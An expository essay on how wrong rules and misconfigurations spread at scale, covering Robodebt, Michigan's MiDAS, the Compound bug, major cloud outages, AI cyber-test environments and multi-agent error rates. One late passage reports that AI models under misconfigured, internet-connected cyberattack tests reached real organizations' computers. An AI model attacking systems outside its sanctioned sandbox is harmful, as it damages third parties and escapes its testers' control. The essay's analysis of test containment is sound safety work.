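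In 2019 the Navy decided to replace the touch-screen throttles on its destroyers with physical ones. Levers make it easy to see and feel that one engine is running faster than the other, but they do not show which console controls the rudder.

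## Faulty rules applied to whole populations

On the John S. McCain, the helmsman noticed almost at once that his wheel had no effect. A government agency that applies a wrong rule to every claimant gets no comparable signal. If the rule creates false debts, the agency's accounts may even look better for a while, because repayments count as savings.

Appeals, like each claimant's own letters, reveal little of the pattern. Suppose an agency makes 1,000 wrong decisions a week, 5% of the people affected appeal, and 50 judges share the appeals. Each judge then hears roughly one such appeal a week, mixed in with ordinary disputes, and could reasonably take it for an isolated mistake. After a year the agency has made 52,000 wrong decisions. Such an error does far less harm per minute than Knight Capital's did, but it continues for years.

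### Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services used a scheme popularly known as Robodebt to recover supposed benefit overpayments. Services Australia, the department's successor, dates the scheme's pilot to early 2015 and its end to late 2019.

People on income support reported their earnings every fortnight, and each payment depended on that fortnight's earnings. The tax office had only yearly totals from employers. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* explains that the system averaged the yearly figure across the fortnights and looked for differences between that average and what people had reported.

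Previously, an officer who found a mismatch usually investigated it, for example by asking the employer for pay records. Under the new system, the department asked the recipient to explain the difference instead. If the recipient did not reply, or could not find payslips that might be five years old, the department used the average to calculate a debt. This in effect shifted the burden of proof from the department to the recipient.

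Suppose a man earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses his job and spends the next 13 on a benefit of A$600 a fortnight, truthfully reporting no earnings. For simplicity, suppose the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100 a fortnight. He is entitled to the full 13 × 600 = A$7,800.

His tax record shows A$26,000 for the year, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The department then calculates

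benefit due = 600 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$150 a fortnight

false debt = 13 × (600 − 150) = A$5,850

and demands back three quarters of what it had correctly paid him.

Averaging does no harm if someone earns the same amount every fortnight. The social policy professor Peter Whiteford points out in Austaxpolicy that such steady earnings are unlikely for people without standard full-time jobs, and especially for students, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide. He told ANU Reporter that he had warned about the flaw in 2017 but thought "they can't possibly have done that."

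Averaging can also err in the recipient's favor. Suppose a woman is on the same benefit all year, earns A$500 a fortnight for half the year and earns nothing for the rest. She should lose 13 × A$200 = A$2,600 in benefit, but averaging treats her as earning A$250 every fortnight, so she loses only 26 × A$75 = A$1,950. The man's false debt arose because averaging moved wages from before his claim into the period when he was on the benefit.

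Expedient overrides in public administration usually happen when managers drop a check from the procedure to save money or time, rather than when someone clicks past a warning. Every later case then goes through without that check. The officers' inquiries had also limited how fast the department could make mistakes. Without them, it increased its reviews from about 20,000 a year to about 20,000 a week in 2016.

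### Legal advice and tribunal rulings

In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might be unlawful. The government included the scheme in its 2015 budget anyway, without changing the law. In August 2018, an outside law firm gave the department a draft opinion that averaging had no legal basis, and the department never asked the firm to finalize it.

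Appeals did not stop the scheme either, because each successful appeal canceled one debt and left the formula in use. In 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled that an average could not by itself prove a debt. The government did not challenge his rulings in a higher forum. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other recipients could not cite them.

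The scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's banking regulator, APRA. The government kept the scheme until November 2019, when it announced it would no longer raise debts based on averaging alone. Days later, in a case brought by a recipient named Deanna Amato, the government agreed to a Federal Court order declaring her debt invalid.

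By then, the scheme had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each, according to Mortgage Business. TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims* reports that the public inquiry found the scheme had caused at least three known suicides.

The government first settled a class action in 2020, agreeing to refund more than A$720 million and pay A$112 million in compensation. The inquiry then uncovered new evidence, and the recipients went back to court. On June 23, 2026, a Federal Court judge approved a further settlement of A$548.5 million (SBS News, *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved*, 2026). The settlement includes A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 registered claimants, an average of A$3,800 each. The total cost to the government now exceeds A$2.4 billion,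 more than the debts it had tried to collect.

Compensation for robodebt victims could itself have counted as income under the benefit rules. In September 2026 the government was preparing a law to exempt it from tax and income tests, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*.

### Was averaging an error?

Robodebt is hard to class with a missed server or a number in the wrong field, because officials chose to use averaging and the program calculated what they wanted. But they were not carrying out the legislators' policy either, because the law based benefits on fortnightly income. The official inquiry's report, *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, concluded that averaging, as the department used it, did not produce accurate results or comply with the law's rules for calculating income.

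The closest category is an expedient override, in which the person does not foresee the harm, since officials dropped the requirement for evidence to recover money cheaply. That might describe some of the officials in 2015, if they expected recipients to correct any wrong figures. It is much less plausible after the public criticism of 2016 and the tribunal rulings of 2017. Once the department had the 2018 draft opinion, it deliberately took a known risk with other people's money by keeping the scheme.

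In a preface reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Catherine Holmes, who led the inquiry, wrote that she had expected to learn how such a "patently unreliable methodology" became part of a government scheme. She was startled by how many other ways the scheme had failed the public. Protections against slips would have made little difference, because a second technician checking the formula would have found that it matched the specification. The department had a pilot, but a pilot helps only if managers look for false debts and treat them as failures.

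Robodebt is therefore useful mainly as evidence of how far a wrong rule can spread once an organization stops checking individual cases. It provides little evidence of how often operators make mistakes.

### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

In Michigan, deliberate rules combined with technical faults. On October 1, 2013, the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which searched benefit claims from the previous six years for fraud. The *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*, issued by the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in one of the lawsuits that followed, describes the rules.

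MiDAS compared claimants' records with the wages that employers reported each quarter. If an employer did not list wages by week, the software divided the total equally among the quarter's 13 weeks, much as Robodebt divided a year's pay among fortnights. Someone who earned $6,500 in five weeks and then lost the job would seem to have earned $500 in each of the next eight weeks while claiming benefits.

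The software then sent the claimant a questionnaire asking whether they had intentionally given false information and why they believed they were entitled to benefits. The second question came with a list of possible answers. Choosing "I needed the money" led to a finding of fraud, even if the claimant had denied giving false information. Failing to reply within 10 days online or 14 days by mail also led to a finding of fraud. Michigan law defines fraud as intentional, but MiDAS had no way to judge intent.

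A claimant's failure to respond was weak evidence of fraud. Many claimants had stopped receiving benefits years earlier and had no reason to check their online accounts. The agency's e-mails did not mention fraud, and it kept sending letters to addresses that had already returned its mail. A claimant who did not appeal within 30 days owed the overpayment plus a penalty of up to four times that amount, and the agency could take the money from tax refunds and wages. Patti Jo Cahoo, the lead plaintiff in the case, received a bill for $7,095 and a penalty of $28,380.

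According to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC*, the consulting firm CSG advised the state to have MiDAS only suggest decisions, which an examiner would then review. CSG also proposed that examiners get a manager's approval before departing from a suggestion, which would have made agreeing with the computer easier than disagreeing. CSG had complained that agency staff were reluctant to find fraud because they considered it too punitive, but that reluctance may have been protecting innocent people.

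MiDAS also had faults that count as misconfigurations. The Detroit Free Press obtained records suggesting that the agency had failed to import some files from its old computer properly. The newspaper's report, which Government Technology republished as *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, also describes a scanning program that was not fully connected to MiDAS. One man faxed a form that MiDAS could not read, and the agency accused him of fraud. The agency would neither confirm nor deny a problem importing data.

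Judges had been describing such faults in individual appeals since April 2014, but the agency did not switch off automatic fraud decisions until August 2015. By April 2015 the backlog of appeals had passed 26,000, according to a state audit described by FOX 17 (2016). The backlog signaled a system-wide problem in a way that no single appeal could, although it also included other kinds of dispute and had begun growing before MiDAS started.

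### How many findings were wrong

The best-known error rate for MiDAS, 93%, comes from an early review of some of its cases, in which 20,965 of 22,427 were reversed (Michigan Building Trades, 2017). *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (State of Michigan, 2017) gives the agency's final count.

| Fraud findings that nobody had appealed | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
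|---|---|---|
| Decided by computer | 40,195 | 85% |
| Flagged by computer, then sent to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| All | 62,784 | 70% |

A reversal means that the agency withdrew the finding of fraud, not that the person's claim was correct. According to the agency, people in most of the reversed cases had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to cheat. The reviewers also threw out every finding that rested only on a failure to reply, so the 85% reversal rate partly reflects a decision about what counts as proof.

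The lower rate for cases with an investigator suggests that human review helped, but the agency may have sent investigators the stronger cases. Even with an investigator involved, almost half of the findings were reversed. Partway through the review, State of Michigan's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributed 72% of the reversals in this group to wages averaged over a quarter, which the investigators and the computer had both used.

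For the same reason, it is hard to say how many decisions were automatic. The agency told the court that only about 14.8% of the findings might have come from "auto-adjudication," although its own review classified 64% as computer decisions. The two figures presumably use different definitions. A case passed through several stages, and either the software or an employee could complete most of them. Employees applied the same decision rules as the software, so the rules determined the outcome either way.

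Appeals had caught few of the errors. During the same period, 4,955 fraud cases were resolved on appeal, about 7% of the total.

### What the courts decided

In November 2015, the U.S. Department of Labor found in an audit that Michigan's practices broke federal law in six ways. For example, the state decided that claimants had lied without having an employee assess their intent. In a 2017 settlement, the state agreed to review the fraud findings, and it later banned findings based solely on discrepancies detected by a computer.

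Claimants who wanted damages had more difficulty. The federal judge in Cahoo's case refused to let five claimants represent about 67,000 others, because people had encountered different faults and suffered different consequences. An error that is obvious in aggregate figures can therefore be hard to litigate as a single claim. In 2023 an appeals court ruled that two agency supervisors were immune from the remaining claims. *Cahoo v. SAS Institute*, as published by FindLaw, leaves open whether the notices were unconstitutional. The court gave weight to two safeguards, the 30-day appeal period and the months or years before the agency took any money from these claimants, although people who never saw the notices could not use them.

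The state courts were more receptive. Grant Bauserman had protested a $19,910 bill on time, but the agency took his tax refund before it reviewed his evidence and found that he owed nothing. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), four of the Michigan Supreme Court's seven justices held that people could sue the state for damages when it violated their rights under the state constitution. The parties settled for $20 million, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024, according to the State of Michigan's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024).

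About 3,000 people share the settlement money, according to *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024), although the agency has said that computer errors led it to wrongly accuse about 40,000 (Michigan Public, 2023). One reason for the difference is a six-month filing deadline, which excluded anyone from whom the state had first collected money before March 9, 2015. By then, the system had been running for 17 months. A short deadline is better suited to sudden injuries than to errors that the public takes more than a year to recognize.

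### Compound and the seven-day repair

A rule can also spread an error through a program that no official controls. Compound, a lending protocol, rewards its users with a token called COMP, whose holders vote on changes to the program. In September 2021 they voted on Proposal 62, which would let the program reward lenders and borrowers at different rates. According to Compound, it passed by 729,781 votes to 0 and took effect on September 29.

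The change contained a software bug rather than a misconfiguration in the strict sense. Kurt Barry, a specialist quoted by NewsBTC, traced the bug to two places where the code used ">" instead of "≥".

The program kept a running reward total for each market and paid users for the increase since their last payment. For example, if a market's total started at 1,000, a user with no earlier record should also have started at 1,000. The program should have filled in that number whenever the market's total was at least 1,000, but the faulty code did so only when the total was above 1,000. In markets that had never paid rewards, the total was still exactly 1,000, so the program treated the user's starting point as zero and paid for 1,000 units of growth that had not happened.

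Customers' deposits were safe, but some users could claim huge rewards. Compound could not fix the program immediately. Any change required two days of review, three days of voting and a two-day wait before it took effect, according to BeInCrypto. Blockworks' *Leading DeFi Protocol Compound Leaked Over $100 Million in Rewards* explains that Compound had adopted this process to stop anyone from rushing through malicious code and to reduce the founding company's control.

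The faulty code had paid out about $70 million by October 1, according to CoinMarketCap. On October 3, someone used a function open to the public to move roughly 200,000 more tokens into the pool it was paying from. A proposal to suspend the rewards went to a vote, but its author canceled it because it would have broken other companies' programs that collected COMP. Token holders approved a repair on October 7 by 1,037,107 votes to none (Young, 2021, *Compound Finance Passes Proposal to Fix COMP Distribution Bug*), but it had to wait two more days to take effect.

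Compound's founder, Robert Leshner, asked recipients to return the tokens but keep 10%, and warned that otherwise their gains would be reported to the tax authorities. He soon called the message "bone-headed." Many users returned tokens, though nobody could force them to.

The delay had already failed once, when Proposal 62 went through the same review and nobody stopped it. A delay exposes a fault only if someone competent uses the time to look for it, and a unanimous vote is not evidence that anyone did.

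A delay may still be worth its cost. Let a be the chance that a proposed change is an attack that the delay would expose, and A the loss it would cause. Let f be the chance that an approved change contains a costly fault, and L the loss per day until repair. If reviewers find no honest faults while they wait, a delay of D days is worth having when

aA > fLD

Suppose 1 proposal in 200 is an attack that would take $400 million, and 1 in 50 introduces a fault that leaks $10 million a day. On average, a seven-day delay then saves $2 million per proposal and costs $1.4 million. A delay of more than ten days would cost more than it saves.

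The calculation assumes that the same delay applies to harmful changes and to repairs. After the incident, Tally, a newsletter about this kind of voting, discussed ways to make repairs faster without also speeding up harmful changes. A small group could hold emergency powers, as at Compound's competitor Aave, or token holders could approve urgent changes faster if a larger share of them agreed. The first option would restore some of the central control that Compound had tried to give up, and an attacker who gained control of the group could misuse its powers. The second would leave the decision to the voters, but enough of them would have to be paying attention on the day of the emergency.

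## Changes sent everywhere at once in cloud platforms and AI testing

Compound needed at least seven days to change its program, while Cloudflare, an American company that delivers and protects other companies' websites, can change a setting within seconds on almost every server it runs.

Engineers divide a platform like Cloudflare's into a data plane and a control plane. The data plane does the work customers pay for, such as delivering web pages. The control plane sets the rules for that work, such as which visitors to block and which server should answer a request. It carries much less traffic than the data plane, but it controls how the whole platform operates.

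Many of these instructions have to travel fast, because a customer under attack wants a new blocking rule to work immediately in every country. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a plan the company published after two large outages, explains that a component called Quicksilver delivers such changes to 90% of its servers within seconds. Cloudflare's engineers used the same component for their own settings, but they released new software much more cautiously, first to employees' traffic and then to growing shares of customers, with automatic rollback if something went wrong. The company concluded that near-instant change was useful in many cases but "rarely necessary."

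### Cloudflare, December 5, 2025

In the first week of December 2025, a serious vulnerability in React, a popular tool for building websites, became public. Cloudflare's firewall held up to 128 kilobytes of each request in memory so it could inspect the contents before passing the request to a customer's site. To protect more sites that use React, engineers began raising this limit to 1 megabyte.

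Cloudflare (2025) described what followed in an account published the same day. While gradually releasing the larger buffer, the engineers noticed that an internal tool for testing firewall rules could not handle the new size. They did not need the tool at the time, and it had no effect on customers' traffic, so they turned it off. They used the global configuration system, which has no staged rollout and which the company was already reviewing because of an outage on November 18.

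Each firewall rule has a filter, which selects certain requests, and an action, such as blocking or logging them. The "execute" action runs another set of rules, and the firewall used it to run the testing tool, which was a set of test rules. Cloudflare had a kill switch for disabling rules that caused problems. Its engineers had used the switch in earlier incidents, and on December 5 they followed the written procedure for it, but nobody had ever used the switch on an "execute" rule. The program correctly skipped the test rules, but a bug that had been in the code for years made it try to process their results anyway. Because there were no results, the program returned an error instead of the customer's website.

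The change went out at 8:47 a.m. UTC and had reached the whole network by 8:48. Automatic alerts led staff to declare an incident at 8:50. They reversed the change at 9:11, and every site was working again a minute later. Spreading the change and undoing it each took about a minute, so staff spent most of the 25 minutes finding the cause and getting access to the tools for reversing it.

The outage hit customers who were still on an older version of Cloudflare's traffic software and used its standard firewall rules. They accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic. (According to the same account, the November and December outages caused errors for nearly all customers, which is hard to reconcile with 28%.) The newer version, written in a programming language that prevents this kind of mistake, kept working. Running two versions therefore limited the reach of the error, although Cloudflare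 had not kept the old one for that purpose and was moving customers off it.

The engineers rolled out the larger buffer gradually, even though it was the urgent change, but switched off an unneeded tool everywhere at once. *Code Orange* explains the speed by the need to stay ahead of attackers, which was a reason to enlarge the buffer but not to switch off the tool. The engineers may have judged the risk by what the tool did, which customers couldn't see, rather than by how the change would be deployed. This was a mild expedient override, since the tool was in the way and they removed it by an approved method.

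### Code in stages, data at once

Google similarly treated software differently from data. Ventrata, a Google customer, reprinted Google's incident report on its status page, *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025). The report describes Service Control, a program that checks whether each request to Google's cloud is authorized and within the customer's quota. On May 29, 2025, Google added code for a new kind of quota check and released it region by region. The rollout exposed no problems because the new code ran only when a certain kind of policy was present, and no such policy existed yet. Knight Capital's five-day rollout had exposed no problems for the same reason.

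On June 12 Google added a quota policy that mistakenly contained blank fields. Because quotas apply worldwide, the database copied the policy to every region within seconds. Service Control could not handle the blanks, so it crashed, restarted, read the same policy and crashed again, in all regions at once. Google had released the faulty code in stages, but not the policy data that activated it.

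CrowdStrike, an American security company, made the same distinction. Its Falcon program runs deep inside the Windows operating system to detect attacks early. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company tested new versions of Falcon on its own computers, then on those of early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. None of this applied to the small files that specified which new attack patterns Falcon should look for. CrowdStrike sent these to everyone at once, so even customers who had delayed the software could receive the latest file immediately.

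In February 2024 CrowdStrike added a type of pattern with 21 fields to its Falcon program, but the program supplied values for only 20. The company's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains why the mismatch stayed hidden for almost five months. All the tests and the first files used a wildcard in the 21st field, which accepts any value, so Falcon never looked for one there. A file released on July 19 specified a value for that field, and Falcon tried to read past the end of its list. Because Falcon ran inside the operating system, Windows crashed too.

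CrowdStrike had a separate program that checked each file before release. The program passed this file because it took the number of fields from the same definition that wrongly specified 21 inputs. A check adds little when it relies on the same mistaken definition as the file it checks.

Cloudflare's outage of November 18, 2025, shows that introducing a change gradually does not help much if its output goes everywhere at once. The company scores each web request for how likely it is to come from a bot. The scoring program reads a file of "features," or traits to look for. A database query produced a new file every five minutes for the whole network. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) explains that engineers were gradually changing access permissions in the database, and that in the parts they had updated, the query also returned duplicate entries. The program normally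 used about 60 features and had reserved memory for 200. When the duplicates pushed a file past 200, the program crashed instead of rejecting the file and keeping the previous one.

The gradual change made the diagnosis harder. The query ran every five minutes, producing a bad file when it ran on an updated part of the database and a good one when it ran on an old part. The network therefore failed and recovered repeatedly, which looked like an attack. Cloudflare's public status page, which another company hosted, happened to fail at the same time, and some staff suspected that an attacker was targeting that too.

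This time the newer traffic software returned error pages. The older version kept working but gave every request a score of zero, so customers who had told Cloudflare to block bots turned away real visitors. Neither version was the safer choice in both outages.

### Outages without a worldwide change

The longest of these outages started with a timing fault rather than a new setting sent everywhere. On the night of October 19–20, 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS) lost the internet address of DynamoDB, a database that many of its other services depend on, in its Northern Virginia region. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces this to a race condition, which appears only when two processes happen to run in a particular order.

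A program called the Planner regularly wrote a new plan of which servers each DynamoDB address should lead to. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, independently applied the plans, so that the system could keep working if one failed. Before starting, an Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use. That night one Enactor was unusually slow. While it worked through its list, another finished applying a much newer plan and began deleting old ones. The slow Enactor, which had made its check long before, then replaced the new plan with its old one. Moments later the clean-up deleted that old plan, and the address no longer led to any servers. The deletion also left the system in a state that none of the Enactors could repair, so engineers had to repair it by hand.

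AWS had confined the plan to one region, and customers with copies of their data elsewhere could still reach those copies. But some users of Redshift, another AWS database, could not run queries anywhere in the world for about an hour and a half, because Redshift looked up their user groups in Northern Virginia.

A larger outage hit Microsoft 365, which about 430 million people use, on November 12, 2026. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) lists it first. *Microsoft Outage Explained* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that most users could not open their mailboxes, that hospitals in Britain canceled some operations, and that one consulting firm estimated the losses at about $7 billion.

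Head Topics' *Microsoft November 12 Outage Caused by July Code Change and Failover Cascade*, a news aggregator's summary of Microsoft's preliminary report, describes a fault that had passed a staged rollout. In July Microsoft changed the code of the gateway servers that connect users to its services. Under heavy load, the new code could make tasks wait for one another until a server stopped responding. The problem was worst on new machines with many processor cores, and Microsoft had tested mainly on weaker ones. Nothing went wrong for more than three months. Then an automatic system moved the traffic of Teams, Microsoft's meeting and chat program, to the gateway that also served e-mail, while nearly 14% of that gateway's capacity was unavailable for another reason.

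When servers froze, Microsoft's traffic software sent their users to healthy ones, which then froze too. Suppose 100 servers share work that would fully occupy 70 of them. If 14 fail, the other 86 run at 81% of capacity, and 10% more traffic raises this to 90%. If ten more then fail, the remaining 76 cannot handle all the work. Microsoft had divided the gateway into units with barriers between them, but the barriers did not hold, and the preliminary report does not explain why.

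The table compares the six outages. The number of computers that crashed in 2024 comes from TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. It is Microsoft's estimate and amounts to less than 1% of Windows machines.

| Outage | Trigger | Missing check | Reach | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 19, 2024 | File that used a 21st field | Whether the program had a 21st value | About 8.5 million computers | 78 minutes to withdraw the file; ten days until about 99% were back |
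| Google Cloud, June 12, 2025 | Policy with blank fields | How the new code handled blanks | All regions | 40 minutes to disable the code everywhere; up to 2 hours 40 minutes in the slowest region |
| AWS, October 20, 2025 | Old plan that replaced a newer one | Whether the plan was still the newest when applied | One region, with some effects elsewhere | About 3 hours for the database; 14½ hours in all |
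| Cloudflare, November 18, 2025 | Oversized feature file | Whether the file fitted, with an older one to fall back on | Most core traffic | About 3 hours for most traffic; 5½ hours in all |
| Cloudflare, December 5, 2025 | Kill switch on an "execute" rule | Whether the switch worked on such rules | 28% of web traffic | 25 minutes |
| Microsoft 365, November 12, 2026 | Extra load on faulty code | How the code behaved on machines with many cores | More than 80% of gateway servers at the peak | Almost 24 hours |

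The operators chose which moments to count as the start and end of an outage. Google's early summary, which another customer posted in TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage* (2025), gave the total as three hours. *Code Orange* puts Cloudflare's November failure at two hours and ten minutes, although Prince's timeline shows about three hours between the first errors and the main repair.

Even so, the differences are too large to be a matter of definition, and how fast an error spread is a poor guide to how long the outage lasted. Cloudflare's December error spread across the network in a minute and was gone in 25 minutes. The AWS and Microsoft failures lasted much longer because removing the cause did not restore the service.

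### Repair tools that fail with the system

Some outages last because the tools for ending them depend on the system that has failed. In both of its outages, Cloudflare found that its security controls kept staff from reaching the tools they needed, and that some internal systems were down. In November, the login page for Cloudflare's control panel used Turnstile, a Cloudflare product that distinguishes people from bots. Turnstile was down, so customers who were not already logged in could not change their settings to route around the failure.

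Google hosted its public status page on the infrastructure that failed in June 2025, so the company took about an hour to post its first notice. Some customers had also put their monitoring on Google's cloud and received no warning. At AWS, engineers had to repair internal tools before they could finish restoring DynamoDB's address.

CrowdStrike's customers were worse off. CrowdStrike withdrew the bad file after 78 minutes, which protected computers that had not yet received it. But a computer that crashes every time it starts may not stay on long enough to download a correction, and then someone has to repair it in person.

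A power failure at a Google data center in the London region on October 20, 2026, combined this problem with a common-mode failure. The site had two electricity feeds, and staff had disconnected feed B for repairs. When a cable fault cut off feed A, an automatic controller should have started the diesel generators. But the controller measured the voltage on feed B at a point before the open switch, where there was still power, so it registered a working supply. Google Cloud (2026) reports that a standby controller ran identical logic and read the same sensors, so it failed in the same way. The standby was useful only if the main controller broke, because any misconfiguration affected both.

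The batteries were designed to last about five minutes. Staff tried to switch the site to another supply remotely, but the controller blocked the command because it still detected voltage on feed B, the same wrong reading that had prevented the automatic response. By the time staff moved the site to a standby supply, the batteries had run out. Restoring most customers' services took just over six hours.

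### When overload outlasts its cause

In other cases, the system stays down even though the tools work and the original fault is gone. Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues call this a metastable failure in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021). A trigger, such as a short interruption, overloads the system, and the overload creates enough extra work to sustain itself.

Retries are a common cause. Suppose a service can answer C requests a second and normally receives L. If an answer takes too long, the sender gives up and tries again, up to k times. Once the service is so far behind that every request times out, it receives L(1 + k) requests a second, and it cannot catch up if

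L(1 + k) > C

With C at 1,000, L at 700 and k at 2, the service normally has 30% of its capacity to spare. After an interruption it receives 2,100 requests a second and spends its time on answers that nobody is still waiting for. The overload continues even after the cause of the interruption is fixed, until engineers cut new requests below 333 a second, stop the retries or raise capacity above 2,100 requests a second.

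The main part of the AWS outage followed this pattern. AWS restored DynamoDB's address at 2:25 a.m. Pacific time, but customers could not start new virtual servers reliably until the afternoon. A management program must hold a lease, or temporary registration, on each physical machine before it can place new virtual servers there. The program relied on DynamoDB to keep the leases current, so many expired while the database was unreachable. When the database came back, the program tried to renew them all at once, but there were so many that attempts timed out before they finished and went back into the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse" and says it had no established procedure for recovering from it.

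Suppose the program can process 500 leases a minute, an attempt expires after five minutes, and 10,000 machines need a lease. The program renews 2,500 leases in the first five minutes. The other 7,500 attempts expire, and the machines' new attempts join the queue behind them. If the program works through the queue in order, it spends the next 15 minutes on the expired attempts, and by then the new ones have expired too. If engineers instead clear the queue and admit 2,000 machines at a time, each group takes four minutes and all 10,000 have leases after 20. AWS's engineers did roughly this at 4:14 a.m., when they limited incoming work and restarted some of the management computers, which emptied their queues. By 5:28 the program held leases on every machine.

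The backlog then moved to the next system, which had to send network settings to all the new servers and fell behind. Automatic health checks failed on servers that did not yet have their settings, so the software took those servers out of service, then put them back when a later check succeeded. The health checks became overloaded, and at some sites the software withdrew healthy capacity. At 9:36 engineers switched off this automatic removal, which ended the connection errors it had caused. They were right to override the safeguard during the emergency because they knew what was triggering it. They turned it back on that afternoon once the servers were stable.

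Google's cloud recovered unevenly in June 2025 for a related reason. Google found the cause within ten minutes and had a switch ready to turn off the faulty code. The switch took effect everywhere within 40 minutes. But in Google's larger regions, so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded the database they all read from. Google had not programmed them to wait random lengths of time before retrying. At Microsoft, waiting traffic overloaded servers as soon as they came back, and engineers had to disconnect the servers in batches, then repair and restart them before letting users in again.

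In *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) classified at least four of 15 major AWS outages over a decade as metastable. They worked from public reports, which often leave out what kept a system down, so the true number may be higher.

In February 2026 a change meant to make Cloudflare's platform safer brought part of it down. As part of its Code Orange program, Cloudflare was automating a manual step that removed customers' internet addresses from its network at their request. According to ITPro's *Cloudflare outage explained*, a bug made the automated step remove addresses that customers were still using, about a quarter of all the address blocks they had brought to Cloudflare, and the incident lasted more than six hours.

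### Misconfigured tests of AI models

AI developers test whether a model could help with cyberattacks by giving it practice targets on a network that is supposed to be cut off from the internet. If a setting leaves the network connected, the model may treat a real organization's computers as part of the exercise, much as NORAD's warning system treated a simulated attack as real. Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that its models had reached real organizations during misconfigured tests.

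A testing environment can also be a shared decision point. Testers usually build one and copy it for many runs, and an outside company may reuse the same design for several developers. One wrong setting in the original could then cause the same accident at each of those developers, even if they have never exchanged code.

If several developers reported such incidents and had all used the same tester, that alone would be weak evidence that the tester caused them. A company that ran 60% of all such tests would have about a 22% chance (0.6³) of having run all three tests in which unrelated failures occurred. Evidence of a common cause would have to come from the settings themselves. The tester would be a common cause if the same template or written instruction had left the route open each time, but not if each developer had connected the test to its own network in its own way.

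In either case, the tester would not be solely responsible. A developer can itself check whether a test can reach the internet, and that check is more useful if it does not rely on the tester's description of the environment. CrowdStrike's file checker failed because it relied on such a description.

### Errors among AI agents

AI agents are programs in which a language model plans and carries out a task in steps. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) broadly found that they are safer with a central coordinator than without one, although the cloud cases might suggest the opposite.

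The researchers compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In the first, agents worked independently and a program combined their answers. In the second, a central coordinator divided the work among the agents and reviewed their results. Agents in a decentralized team discussed the task with one another, and a hybrid team had both a coordinator and direct discussion. The researchers tested 180 combinations of arrangement, model and task, using models from three families and four sets of tasks: financial analysis, web research, planning in a crafting game and office work. They gave every arrangement the same tools and a comparable computing budget, so that a team could not do better simply by using more computation.

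By their measure, independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times relative to a single agent, and teams with a central coordinator amplified them 4.4 times. They attribute the difference to the fact that nobody checks an independent agent's mistake before it enters the combined answer, whereas a coordinator might catch it. This fits Sah and Stiglitz's model, in which fewer bad projects get through when a second reviewer checks them.

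These multipliers are better for ranking the arrangements than for predicting how many tasks a team will get wrong. They cannot mean that the independent teams failed 17.2 times as often, because single agents in the study already failed often. If a single agent fails at half its tasks, a team can fail at most twice as often.

A coordinator did not always help either. Teams with one did 80.9% better than a single agent on financial analysis, because the agents could work on separate parts of the problem. In planning tasks where each step depended on the last, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. The researchers' statistical model, which predicts performance from features of the task and the team, explained only about half of the variation.

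The study also measures a different risk from the one in the cloud outages. Its coordinators caught errors made by the agents below them, one task at a time. Cloudflare's and Google's errors were in a central instruction that every server applied. If a company ran 1,000 agent teams from one coordinator program, the program could catch agents' errors every day, but one wrong setting in it could still make all 1,000 teams fail. To measure that risk, researchers would have to put a fault in the coordinator and count how many teams acted on it.

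## Design features that limit the damage, and how well they work

Engineers will sometimes give a wrong setting to a coordinator that runs 1,000 agent teams, however carefully they check it. The harm depends on the limits around the coordinator and on how quickly somebody can undo the mistake.

### Hard limits at the output

A hard limit does the most good at the output, the last point before an action takes effect, because there it works whichever earlier component went wrong. Knight Capital had a $2 million limit on the account that collected its unwanted trades, but had not connected it to the order router. The SEC's figures show roughly what the connection would have been worth. Knight built up $3.5 billion of unwanted purchases and $3.15 billion of unwanted sales in 45 minutes, or 2,700 seconds:

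$6,650 million ÷ 2,700 seconds ≈ $2.5 million a second

A connected limit would have tripped in about a second, assuming trading ran at an even pace. The actual time could differ by a few seconds if trading started slowly or in a burst.

The limit could also have been much looser. Knight lost about 7 cents for every dollar of unwanted positions. If that ratio had held throughout, the losses would have been:

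| Limit on the account | Time until it trips | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 0.8 seconds | $140,000 |
| $20 million | 8 seconds | $1.4 million |
| $200 million | 81 seconds | $14 million |
| None connected (what happened) | 45 minutes | $460 million |

The first three losses are probably too high, because Knight's own trading had moved prices less by then. Even the $200 million limit would have prevented about 97% of the loss.

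A looser limit trips less often by mistake. Knight's router handled at least 1% of all trading in listed American shares, so stopping it by mistake would have interrupted many legitimate trades. The account also held positions from other sources, so a limit of $2 million might have tripped on an ordinary busy morning. After a few such false alarms, somebody would probably have raised the limit or turned it off.

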